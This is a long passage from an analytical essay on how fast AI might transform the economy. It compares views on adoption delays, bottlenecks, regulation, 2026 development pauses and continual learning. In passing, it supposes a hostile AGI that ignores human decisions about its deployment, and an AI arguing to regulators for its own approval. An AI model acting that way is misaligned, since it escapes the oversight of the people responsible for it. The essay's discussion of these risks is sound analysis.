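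Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, defines AGI as a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can, without supervision, do the kinds of things ambitious adults do. These include founding and running companies, doing research, and controlling an unfamiliar robot after very little practice. He stresses that nothing like this exists yet.

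AGI under that definition has an enterprising immigrant's abilities, so the only question is when someone will build it. Davidson's definition of AGI covers virtually all cognitive tasks and doesn't mention initiative. The two definitions are close in practice. People already earn money by finding customers, learning how a firm works and planning its reorganisation, so AI that could do all paid cognitive work could do those tasks too.

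Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do research and development for each new use of AGI. Economists who see AI as an ordinary technology assume that people will have to do this work, while many people who expect language models to lead to AGI agree that it is necessary but think AI will do it. Byrnes expects one AGI design to be as adaptable as the human brain. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and any of them who wants to take up industrial design can learn it without a research project.

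### Slow adoption as a sign of missing capability

Patel thinks an AI worker with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and immediately pick up what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, because employers find it hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive. Economists call this a lemons market. With AI, a firm that had vetted one worker could run more copies of it.

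Firms hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel would expect AI workers to spread very fast. He therefore rejects the common explanation that AI's use outside programming is limited because technology takes time to spread. He calls this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse, and thinks the models lack the necessary abilities. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks firms would spend trillions on AI that could replace them. By his rough estimate in December 2025, AI companies' revenue was too low by a factor of about 10,000. His argument would hold equally well if the factor were 100 or 1,000.

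His reasoning is valid. If AGI would spread quickly and current AI hasn't, then current AI isn't AGI. But few people on the other side would disagree with that conclusion, and it doesn't follow that missing capability explains the whole delay. Suppose a model could do a third of an office's work, but only after two years of reorganisation. Either better AI or a faster reorganisation would remove the delay, so it makes little sense to name only the AI's limits or only the slow reorganisation as the cause.

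Patel's way of judging capability also makes his claim hard to refute. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Because AI companies still weren't earning trillions, he decided his earlier definition of AGI had been too narrow. He may be right, but anyone who treats low revenue as proof of low capability will never find a case of very capable AI that spread slowly.

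The two explanations predict different patterns of use. If firms mainly need time to reorganise, they should keep finding new uses for a model for years after its release, even if nobody builds a better one. If the models mainly lack ability, use should level off quickly and then jump when a better model comes out, including at firms that haven't changed how they work. Developers release new models so often that it's hard to observe either pattern on its own.

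Differences in how much value workers produce are another reason why AI's economic effect might lag behind impressive test results and then catch up suddenly. In a fuller text of his essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in office work, while copies of an AI model are all about equally capable. People who compare a model with the median worker will therefore overestimate how much value it can add. Once a model matches the best workers, its effect could be explosive.

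### Integration work and the Bun port

AI could speed up its own adoption most directly by doing the technical work involved. In the invoice clerk's office, this work includes connecting the model to the accounting software and working out undocumented exceptions. A 2026 software project gives some idea of how much faster such work could become.

Bun is a set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner began writing it in the programming language Zig in 2021. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating it into another language, Rust, largely with a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released. Translating a large program is a typical obstacle to modernising an organisation's software, because the new version has to do everything the old one did, including things nobody has written down.

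*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, describes how Sumner divided the work into four parts, each with its own copy of the code and 16 instances of Claude. These 64 instances rewrote all 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and two reviews checked every change for faults. At first, the computer couldn't compile the result into a working program, so Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 errors.

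The port took 11 days, and Sumner supervised it for most of that time. Sumner says, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that he read the outputs by hand to look for problems and told Claude to change the procedure when he found any. He hadn't expected the experiment to succeed, but changed his mind after a few days, when a large share of Bun's tests passed. Later in July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed version of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

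The conditions for the port were unusually good. Bun had a million automatic checks of its behaviour that worked regardless of the language it was written in, so Sumner could get good evidence that the new version worked without personally checking each of more than a million added lines. An accounts department has no such checks for the exceptions its clerk knows by heart. Sumner also knew the program well and could decide to adopt the result. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, which made approval easier but gives him a reason to present its model favourably. The port is good evidence that AI can greatly shorten technical integration when success is easy to check, but it isn't evidence about delays caused by auditors, customers or the law.

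### Getting around slow organisations

An established firm may be unwilling to reorganise even with excellent integration tools, but AI that could run companies could run a new firm instead of having to persuade the old one. The new firm could keep orderly records from its first day, while the clerk's employer might need years to put its old records in order. If the new firm's costs were much lower, it could win customers from the older firm, which would then have to copy it or shrink.

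Adoption through new firms would happen only as fast as customers switched suppliers and the firms obtained money, premises and permits. That might take months for an online service, but it would take much longer for a hospital or an electricity network.

AI-run firms would also need customers. Immigrants spend their wages in the economy they join, and a reader of Byrnes's post questioned whether AI could be a consumer in the same sense. Byrnes replied that an economy doesn't depend on demand for films and cars. He noted that Jeff Bezos spends about $2 billion a year on rockets, and said AI could spend money on ambitious projects chosen by its programmers, such as curing cancer. A commenter argued that it matters who directs the spending, because AI that doesn't choose its own spending merely adds to its owners' finances. Byrnes regards much of this as accounting and is more interested in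 what the AIs are doing. But ownership does matter for the speed of adoption, since a human owner can decide whether an AI-run firm expands.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that AI could also help remove legal barriers by persuading regulators. Superhuman AI might convince them, honestly and with good evidence, to allow wider use so that it can cure diseases. It could also prepare safety studies and answer officials' questions much faster than a company's staff can.

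How much this helps depends on why the barrier exists. Good evidence can persuade an official who doubts that a system is safe. It won't do much to persuade workers who oppose the system because they correctly expect to lose their jobs. A regulator also has reason to distrust a system's arguments for its own approval, especially if the system is much more persuasive than any person. Davidson himself expects people to remain cautious about handing decisions to AI even when the case for doing so is compelling, because many will find it creepy.

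### Holding back the best systems

Adoption could also speed up suddenly if AI companies had been delaying it. A company can use its chips to serve customers or to improve its AI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* points out that a company with AI good enough to automate AI research might prefer to use its chips for research, since faster progress would put it further ahead. Its AI would then become more capable while having little effect on the rest of the economy. Once the gains from automated research had run out, the company would have a strong reason to start selling, and it might release superhuman AI to the market all at once.

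Davidson thinks even a company that prioritises research will probably sell whatever is easy to deploy, because sales bring in money and attract investors. Other companies may specialise in products for the wider economy. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became capable of disempowering humanity. Adding $3 trillion corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, but he expected AI that capable to be able to do more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%. The 15% covers fast capability takeoffs and ordinary delays in adoption as well as companies holding AI back, and he describes the figure as especially unreliable.

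The Bun port is a small example of developers using a model before their customers can, but using a model internally for a few months is very different from withholding one for years. Even after a sudden release, firms would still have to connect their systems and change their routines, so a fast impact takeoff would depend on AI doing most of that work.

### The sonic boom argument

Some people expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its capabilities and then arrive all at once. If AI improves faster than firms can reorganise around it, firms may skip partial automation and wait for a system that can take over whole jobs.

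For example, suppose a firm could spend $3 million and a year reorganising its work around a model that handles some of its tasks, and would then save $2 million a year. If AI that can completely replace the workers arrives five years after the reorganisation begins and makes the new arrangement obsolete, the firm will have saved $8 million, for a net gain of $5 million. If the replacement arrives after two years, the firm will have saved only $2 million, for a net loss of $1 million. The faster AI improves, the less often partial automation is profitable.

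According to this argument, a firm might turn down a useful model because it expects a much better one soon. Patel's account leaves out this reason for slow adoption. It could also explain how a long period with little economic effect might come just before a period of very fast change.

But firms have to expect the better system and be willing to wait for it. Many would adopt any tool that pays for itself within months, which helps explain why partial automation can still happen quickly where it needs little reorganisation. Firms that skip the intermediate systems also don't pay for them, so the sonic boom needs investors who will keep funding better models without much revenue from the current ones.

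These routes all depend on people using AI, or at least allowing its use. Davidson's forecast for a hostile AGI does not, because human decisions about deployment would stop limiting AI's effect once AI systems could ignore them and did. Whether this happens depends mostly on whether developers can make AI reliably follow human intentions, which is a separate question from how quickly firms adopt it.

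### Where AI differs from immigrants

There is good evidence that skilled immigrants contribute a great deal. Conversable Economist's *Measuring Benefits of High Skilled Immigration* (2025) describes a comparison of American firms that entered a lottery for H-1B visas, which let firms hire skilled foreigners. The winners produced 27% more than otherwise identical firms that lost, and they employed just as many native workers. Immigrants also start businesses at twice the rate of native-born Americans, according to the economics website Econlib.

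These findings support the claim that newcomers can add a lot to an economy, but they don't show how quickly an average newcomer does so. Someone can find casual work within weeks and still need many years to reach a position of responsibility. The immigrants in Byrnes's argument are already skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial. A fair comparison with AGI also has to account for their references, professional contacts and record of past work. AI could build a record quickly, because each copy's successes and failures are evidence about the others, but this also means that a serious mistake by one copy could make customers distrust all of them.

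The lottery also shows that ability isn't enough, since the law kept the losing firms from hiring the skilled workers they had chosen. *High Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good for the U.S.* describes a skilled technologist who had lived in the country for over a decade but had to rush to find another job to stay when their employer shut down.

#### Licences and liability

Immigrants who are admitted have a legal standing that AI lacks. They can sign contracts, own property, qualify as doctors or auditors, and be held liable in court for their mistakes. AI systems are legally property, so a firm can't pass liability to one, and a client who suffers a loss can't sue one.

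Defenders of the analogy can reply that companies already do most of these things without being people. An AI worker wouldn't need a bank account or liability insurance if its employer had them. Where the law requires a licensed person, one professional could approve the work of many AI workers.

Having AI do the work and a licensed professional check and approve it would remove much of the delay, but the professional's time would still set a limit. If an audit now takes a licensed auditor 100 hours, and the law requires at least five hours of personal checking, each auditor could approve up to 20 times as many audits. Better AI couldn't raise that number unless the law changed or auditors stopped checking properly.

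#### Numbers

Immigrants usually arrive in small numbers compared with the existing workforce, so courts, banks and licensing offices can handle them through normal procedures. But millions of AI workers could arrive within weeks, and institutions that process a few thousand applications a month might be overwhelmed, however capable the applicants were.

Byrnes argues that there isn't a fixed supply of work for additional workers to use up. When a population grows, people produce more and buy more, and most products become cheaper as firms gain experience and produce on a larger scale. He thinks the same would be true of AGIs. However, he compares them to gradual population growth, which an economy might adjust to much more easily than to a sudden influx.

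There is little historical evidence on how a sudden influx of intelligence would affect economic growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, the economist Matt Clancy accepts that growth has sometimes sped up dramatically, for example when poorer Asian economies were catching up with richer ones, but he notes that economists don't usually attribute any of those episodes to such an influx. He also points out that earlier transformative technologies didn't lead to explosive growth. He therefore doubts that AI will, although the lack of a precedent also makes it hard to rule out a much faster change.

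#### Physical work

An immigrant arrives with a body that can drive a van or repair a roof, whereas AI needs a machine for physical work. Patel thinks the obstacle is mostly a lack of intelligence, because people can learn to do useful work with existing remote-controlled robots after very little training, and AI that learned like a person should be able to do the same. That is a good reply to the claim that robots aren't advanced enough. But someone still has to manufacture and install a robot for each physical job, while AI for office work can run on existing chips.

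Research also includes steps that can't go as fast as thought. In Epoch AI's *Not So Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Luis Garicano accepts that AI could greatly accelerate growth but expects several obstacles to slow it down. One of his examples is biotechnology, where AI could suggest as many new proteins as anyone wanted, but a company developing one into a medicine would still have to grow it, test it and wait to see what it does in patients.

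### Adoption before AGI

The immigrant analogy applies to AI that can step into a job and work out the rest without help. It is less useful for understanding a model that does half the job and needs a person for the other half. AI that assists workers spreads slowly because they have to learn to use it and their employers have to rearrange the work, while AI that replaces them can spread much faster. A publisher can switch from an illustrator to an image generator in an evening, but the illustrator might take years to learn to use the same software well.

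If AI becomes more capable gradually, as Christiano expects, systems slightly worse than AGI will come first. These might do most of a job but fail to notice when they need help, so firms would have to design procedures to catch their mistakes. Adoption would become easier step by step. Byrnes expects a more abrupt change because he thinks AGI will come from a new kind of learning algorithm rather than from further work on language models. In that case, experience with language models might reveal very little about how fast AGI would spread.

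Most of the takeoff Davidson measures, from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, happens before AGI arrives. Byrnes's argument mainly covers the end of that period and afterwards, but this can still make a large difference to the length of impact takeoff. Suppose capability takeoff lasts three years, and adoption is so slow that firms are using AI for only 20% of cognitive tasks when AGI arrives. If AGI then takes over nearly all the rest within two years, impact takeoff is shorter than capability takeoff. If licensing rules, equipment shortages and human caution also slow the adoption of AGI, impact takeoff could instead last the ten years Davidson expects.

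## The view that institutions and human decisions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities improve very quickly (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count AI as a "normal" technology, alongside ones as important as electricity and the internet, because people and organisations decide how to use it and take a long time to change how they work. If they are right, the deployment loop stays weak however capable AI becomes, and impact takeoff is slow.

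### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require new laws, social norms or company structures. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make simple apps with it are early adopters. Each stage has its own delays, so a sudden improvement in methods doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

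Better methods make some products much easier to build, but the need to test safely can slow others down. Developers can now make a translation app with little effort, and the program AlphaZero learned to beat everyone at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. That took more than two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game, so developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

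Another of their examples is less convincing now. They point out that a social media site's recommendation system can need about a million lines of ordinary code around the AI model, however general the model is. AI can now write much of that code, as Sumner's port of Bun showed.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of model behind modern chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise. For example, the health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its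 inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results relied partly on information that would come too late to be useful in practice.

These cases show that organisations can ignore better methods for decades, but safety may not be the whole explanation. An organisation loses little by keeping a simple model when a complex one predicts people's behaviour only slightly better, but it would lose much more by turning down AI that could do most of its work.

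Regulators often enforce the caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to add rules as new dangers appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as automatic trading halts.

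### Why electrification took decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think that outside dangerous fields, the main delay is the time organisations need to change. Their chief example is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Electric power alone did little for factories' efficiency. The large gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers, who had more autonomy in the new factories. Firms in many industries had to experiment to find the best arrangements.

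A firm that gives AI to its invoice clerk might have a similar experience. If a manager still approves all payments on Fridays, matching invoices in seconds won't get suppliers paid much sooner. The firm would gain more by changing who approves payments and when, but it would first have to find out which payments are safe to release without a manager.

Software can reach users much faster than electric motors could, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". Even when a company gives hundreds of millions of people access to a new model in a day, those people still need time to change how they work. They accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it makes adoption feel much faster than it is, because people have to decide straight away whether to use each new tool.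 In the 1990s, by contrast, people could get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house while they waited for computers to become cheaper.

Changes that require many organisations to agree are even less predictable. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the costs of not modernising are enormous and obvious. Earlier technologies have also removed many of the delays that were easy to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up steps that weren't bottlenecks, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the bottlenecks in place.

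In law, some of the gains may also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage, and the court has more to read. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, add that rules against practising law without a licence may keep consumers from using AI's legal abilities at all.

### Self-improving AI and limits outside it

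Narayanan and Kapoor locate the delays in society, so they don't think their forecast depends on AI progress slowing down. They say in the guide that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

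The words in brackets add a recommendation to the forecast. Someone could test the prediction that a hospital's approval process will slow AI down. The claim that it should do so is a judgement about safety, which could be right even if hospitals abandon the process next year. Narayanan and Kapoor openly make both claims, but evidence for the forecast isn't evidence for the recommendation.

Better AI can also ease some limits that are external to it. A better model might be able to handle the invoice clerk's disorderly records, or old software that nobody has documented. Better AI has much less effect on a limit if someone can refuse permission, or if a physical process takes a fixed time. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for laws, liability and experiments on people, and weaker for the technical work of adoption.

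Their more recent writing gives more weight to self-improvement. They had already conceded in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example of such a discontinuity. He still thinks nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

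In September 2026, responding to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's AI research its models do, Narayanan argued that people can give work to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task. People would be left with the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He expects them to remain a bottleneck, and he welcomes this because it gives them opportunities to oversee what AI is doing. The exception is a closed loop in which AI develops its successors without people. He thinks that could upset the balance between human and AI control, and that regulators should concentrate on it.

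The argument about slow adoption also covers only some of AI's effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay excludes military AI. In a May 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. A criminal who uses AI to break into a bank doesn't need the bank's auditors to approve the software. Slow institutions may therefore delay AI's benefits more than its harms.

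### Resistance and caution

Davidson expects three causes of delay: the ordinary work of deployment, resistance from people AI would replace, and caution about handing decisions to AI. Better AI should reduce the first but could increase the other two.

AI that could replace accountants gives the whole profession a reason to lobby for rules that reserve its work for people, while a tool that saves each accountant an hour a day threatens few people. Narayanan warned in his July talk that if AI researchers let AI take over much of their work without setting clear boundaries, the political backlash against AI will be even stronger. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists political headwinds, court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems as reasons why deployment takes time, and criticizes people for dismissing them all with vague remarks about competitive pressure.

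Competition does weaken some kinds of caution. Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a person approve every AI decision rarely lasts. Either the person starts approving everything without checking carefully, or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. They place more hope in audits, in monitoring that alerts people when something unusual happens, and in systems that stop safely when they fail.

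Competition can also reward caution when regulators have power. Cruise, a self-driving car company, expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It then lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is a large part of why it fell behind. This example depends on crashes being easy to see and officials being able to take cars off the road. But a firm that hands its purchasing decisions to AI too early might make expensive mistakes for years before anyone outside noticed.

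### The weak-link argument

Even if AI does most of a process extremely fast, the remaining steps can keep the whole process slow. Economists call these steps weak links or bottlenecks. Suppose a process takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of it 100 times faster while the other 10 days stay as they were. The automated part now takes 0.9 days, so the whole process takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. In general,

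overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *x* + *x*/*s*),

where *x* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI became 1,000 times faster at its 90% instead of 100 times, the overall speed-up would rise only from 9.2 to 9.9. If AI instead took on 99% of the work at the original 100-fold speed, the whole would be about 50 times faster. Once AI is fast, extending it to more steps matters much more than making it faster still.

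In his debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu in Asterisk, Matt Clancy uses this reasoning to explain why a century of automation hasn't made growth accelerate. He supposes that inventing anything requires completing every one of a huge number of tasks. Machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees people to work on the rest. But new ideas become harder to find, so each task needs 1% more work each year. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2% a year. In this model, growth can explode only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task.

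Davidson replies that AI able to do 90% of tasks would also speed up the research needed to automate the other 10%. If that research would take people 18 years without AI, a ninefold speed-up would cut it to two. Besiroglu adds that investors have more reason to automate the remaining work as it becomes more expensive relative to everything else. He also thinks severe bottlenecks would delay explosive growth without preventing it. When the last one disappeared, the economy would suddenly benefit from all the earlier automation that bottlenecks had held back.

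Clancy answers that the incentive to automate has long existed. Wages have risen and firms spend much more on research than they used to, yet growth hasn't accelerated. Besiroglu thinks AI is different because earlier machines automated small parts of production, and each required expensive, coordinated changes elsewhere. AI that could do everything a person can might take over many tasks at once. Developers can also improve AI by adding computing power, whereas earlier automation depended much more on engineers' ingenuity.

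Besiroglu's answer is convincing for work that AI can't yet do but could learn, but it doesn't apply to required waiting. If the law gives residents 30 days to object to a new building, AI can't shorten that period by preparing a better application. Nor can it speed up a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years, unless researchers find evidence that regulators will accept sooner. The disagreement between Davidson and Narayanan is therefore partly about what makes up the last 10%. Davidson would treat Narayanan's hard-to-specify work between tasks as more cognitive work for AI to learn, while Narayanan expects people to keep doing it.

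### Bottlenecks after AGI

The economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled what happens to bottlenecks in the long run, in a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, makes two assumptions. The first is that AGI makes it possible to replace a person in any kind of work with some finite amount of computing power. The second is that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work,

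work done = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power assigned to the work, and *α* is the computing power needed to match one person.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or it becomes ever more valuable. Possible examples are producing energy, doing science and delivering goods. Other work is accessory, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. This might include crafts and fine dining.

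In Restrepo's model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose it left one bottleneck to people. Computers would do more and more of everything else, but the number of people would stay the same, so their work would become scarcer and more valuable. At some point it would be worth automating, even if that took a thousand times as much computing power as other tasks. The same reasoning covers therapy and nursing if they turn out to be bottlenecks, because Restrepo treats the value of a human touch as a higher *α*, meaning that the work takes more computing power to automate. If they are accessory work, the economy may leave them to people.

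Restrepo says how the transition unfolds depends on whether computing power or knowledge is scarcer, but gives no dates. If computing power is scarcer, firms automate each occupation's tasks gradually, starting with those that are cheapest to automate. If knowledge is scarcer, AI can't yet do some of the tasks, and automation comes in jumps as developers work out how to automate each one.

The model also doesn't predict ever-faster growth. Once all bottlenecks are gone, output grows as fast as computing power, or faster by a constant factor if AI also does scientific research. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so AI in his model can't speed up chip production. That assumption removes one of the feedback effects in Davidson's model, so the lack of explosive growth in Restrepo's model is weak evidence that it won't happen.

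The model also leaves out institutions. A law that reserves a job for people would have the same effect as an infinite *α*, because no amount of computing power could legally replace them. Restrepo's first assumption excludes this case. He shows that profit-seeking firms would eventually remove every bottleneck they were allowed to remove, which doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about permission.

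Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, also tries to answer that argument. His April 2026 draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can do, including physical tasks through a robot. If some task still needs a person, AGI by this definition hasn't arrived. He therefore thinks economists who expect bottlenecks to keep growth modest are really predicting that AGI is decades away.

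This follows from Cunningham's definition, but it applies only to bottlenecks caused by limits on what AI can do. An AI system might be able to perform an audit perfectly and still lack the legal right to sign it. Cunningham argues separately that if AI makes it possible to produce far more, such rules have to hold output increasingly far below what it could be, and people have a growing incentive to evade them or move somewhere without them.

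That pressure will be strong where customers can easily switch to a supplier abroad. It will be weaker for a hospital, which can't move its patients to another country and could lose its licence. Air traffic control shows that even very large costs don't guarantee reform, although the gains Cunningham has in mind would be many times larger.

He also answers the objection that adoption takes decades with a numerical example. Suppose AGI doubles the economy's potential output every year, and actual output closes 3.5% of the gap each year. Closing half of a fixed gap would take 20 years. But this gap keeps growing, so actual output nearly triples in five years and is soon almost doubling every year. The economy would then be growing faster than any in history, even though its output would stay at about 7% of its potential.

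The calculation depends on how adoption is delayed. Cunningham assumes that firms benefit a little from each improvement as soon as it appears. If every improvement instead took 20 years to have any effect, output would grow no faster than before for 20 years and then begin to double annually. Real delays are probably a mixture of the two. An office that has already reorganised around one model can use a better one within days, but a new factory may take years to build. Growth can therefore be rapid even if adoption is slow on average, as long as some parts of the economy can adopt AI quickly and grow large enough to raise overall growth.

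### Decisions to slow AI in 2026

In 2026, human decisions slowed AI development as well as adoption. OpenAI paused training and shelved its planned model GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Data centres were also cancelled and grid approvals in Texas were paused, both of which limit how quickly companies can add computing power.

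These decisions affected the two loops differently. A training pause directly slows the improvement loop. Shelving a model slows the deployment loop because customers can't use it, but research slows only if the company also stops using the model internally. Losing a data centre can slow both loops, because both need chips.

If a company pauses once for a month and then continues at its old speed, its later models arrive about a month late, which makes little difference to a takeoff lasting three years. The delay may be shorter if researchers keep working on new methods during the pause, and competitors who don't pause aren't delayed.

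Safety work that must be repeated for each new model could limit the pace for much longer. Suppose each model takes three months to develop and three months to make safe, a six-month cycle. If AI makes development three times faster but doesn't speed up safety work, the cycle still takes four months, and three of those are safety work. This limit lasts only as long as people insist on doing the safety work themselves. If they trust AI to test its successors, safety work speeds up too, but they then depend on AI for their evidence that the next model is safe.

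A company whose data centre is cancelled can try to build elsewhere, and officials can resume approvals. Either setback might delay construction for years, given how long large projects take, but it becomes a lasting limit only if most places with enough electricity refuse new data centres.

Governments could make some limits permanent. Narayanan quotes an OpenAI statement from September 2026 that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, and that the decision should depend partly on "informed democratic choices". *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns against rules that treat all use of AI to improve AI as a danger. A law requiring human control wouldn't have to slow research much. By the weak-link calculation, if people had to do a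 tenth of the original work themselves, research could still go almost ten times faster.

Laws on AI development are also harder to enforce across borders than laws on its use. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that attempts to keep capable AI from spreading would constantly erode. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They also think rival states can match the best systems within months. If so, a pause in one country would delay capable AI by only a few months unless other countries also paused. A country can much more easily decide who may practise medicine or sign audits within its own borders. Institutions therefore have a better chance of lengthening impact takeoff than capability takeoff.

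### Where the historical comparison fails

Much of the delay in Paul David's history came from people having to work out how to use electric motors. The motors couldn't redesign a factory, hire its workers or write its training manuals. AI may be able to do some of that work, and the comparison with skilled immigrants assumes that AGI could do nearly all of it.

In 2025, people were still doing this work. The guide describes OpenAI sending engineers to work with the machinery company John Deere and with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that AI companies have begun to accept that better models alone won't remove the barriers to adoption. But Davidson's 100%-AI could do most of those engineers' work, so although the need for them now is good evidence about current models, it is poor evidence about AGI.

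History is a better guide to delays that planning can't remove. Factory owners had to construct new buildings as well as design them, and they had to test new arrangements with real workers. How much of the 40 years AI could have saved depends on how much of that time went to design rather than to construction and trials. AI could also reduce the number of trials by learning from every firm at once, if firms were willing to share their records.

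The comparison may make adopting AI look too easy in one respect. A factory owner who had learned to use electric motors could rely on that knowledge for years. If AI models change every few months, a firm may have to keep revising its procedures. The invoice clerk's employer could learn which payments one model gets wrong and design checks to catch them, only to find that the next model makes different mistakes that those checks miss.

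## The view that AI must be deployed in order to improve

An invoice clerk keeps getting better at the job with experience. The clerk might learn that one supplier always charges for delivery twice, and will remember it the next day. A language model usually doesn't improve this way. Its abilities depend on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers normally stop changing these once they release the model. If someone tells the model about the supplier, it can use the information for the rest of that session, because the conversation is part of its input. It won't have the information in the next session unless someone has saved it where the model can find it.

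Continual learning is the ability to go on acquiring lasting skills and knowledge from experience without losing earlier ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a test of this ability, describes it with the formula

(*θ*′, *s*′) = *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*),

where *θ* is the model's parameters, *s* is whatever the system keeps outside the model, such as notes, *e* is new experience, and *U* is the procedure that turns experience into new parameters, new notes or both. Changing the parameters can damage what the model already knows. Researchers noticed this in 1989, and it became known as catastrophic forgetting. Notes avoid the problem, but the model has to find the right one at the right moment, and some skills are hard to write down.

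If AI can become good at most jobs only by doing them, then adoption contributes to AI's capabilities as well as its impact. Anything that slows the deployment loop would also slow the improvement loop, so capability takeoff could not get far ahead of impact takeoff.

### Skills that nobody can teach in advance

Dwarkesh Patel blames slow adoption on missing abilities, and he thinks continual learning is the most important of them. He made this case on his Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, which might be acceptable from a new employee, but the models stayed at five. His human editors became very good by noticing small things themselves and working out what his audience liked. When he corrected a model's draft paragraph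 by paragraph, its suggestions improved partway through the session, but by the next session it had lost everything it had learned about his taste.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one. No pupil would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became.

In his December essay, Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that the training wouldn't be worth the trouble, because each laboratory prepares slides differently and every job includes a hundred such judgements a day, which change from one day to the next. People are valuable, in his view, because they can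 learn to make these judgements from a few words of feedback.

Patel therefore thought that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even if firms had collected much more training data. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Patel underrates the ways around the problem. A user can save good examples and give them to the model at the start of every session. Patel complained that a coding model kept undoing an improvement because its summary of their earlier work left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the code, as human programmers do. He also points out that people are expensive to train and that some employees bring in no profit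 for years. A company that spent as much on adapting a model might do far better than Patel did, and it could then copy the result.

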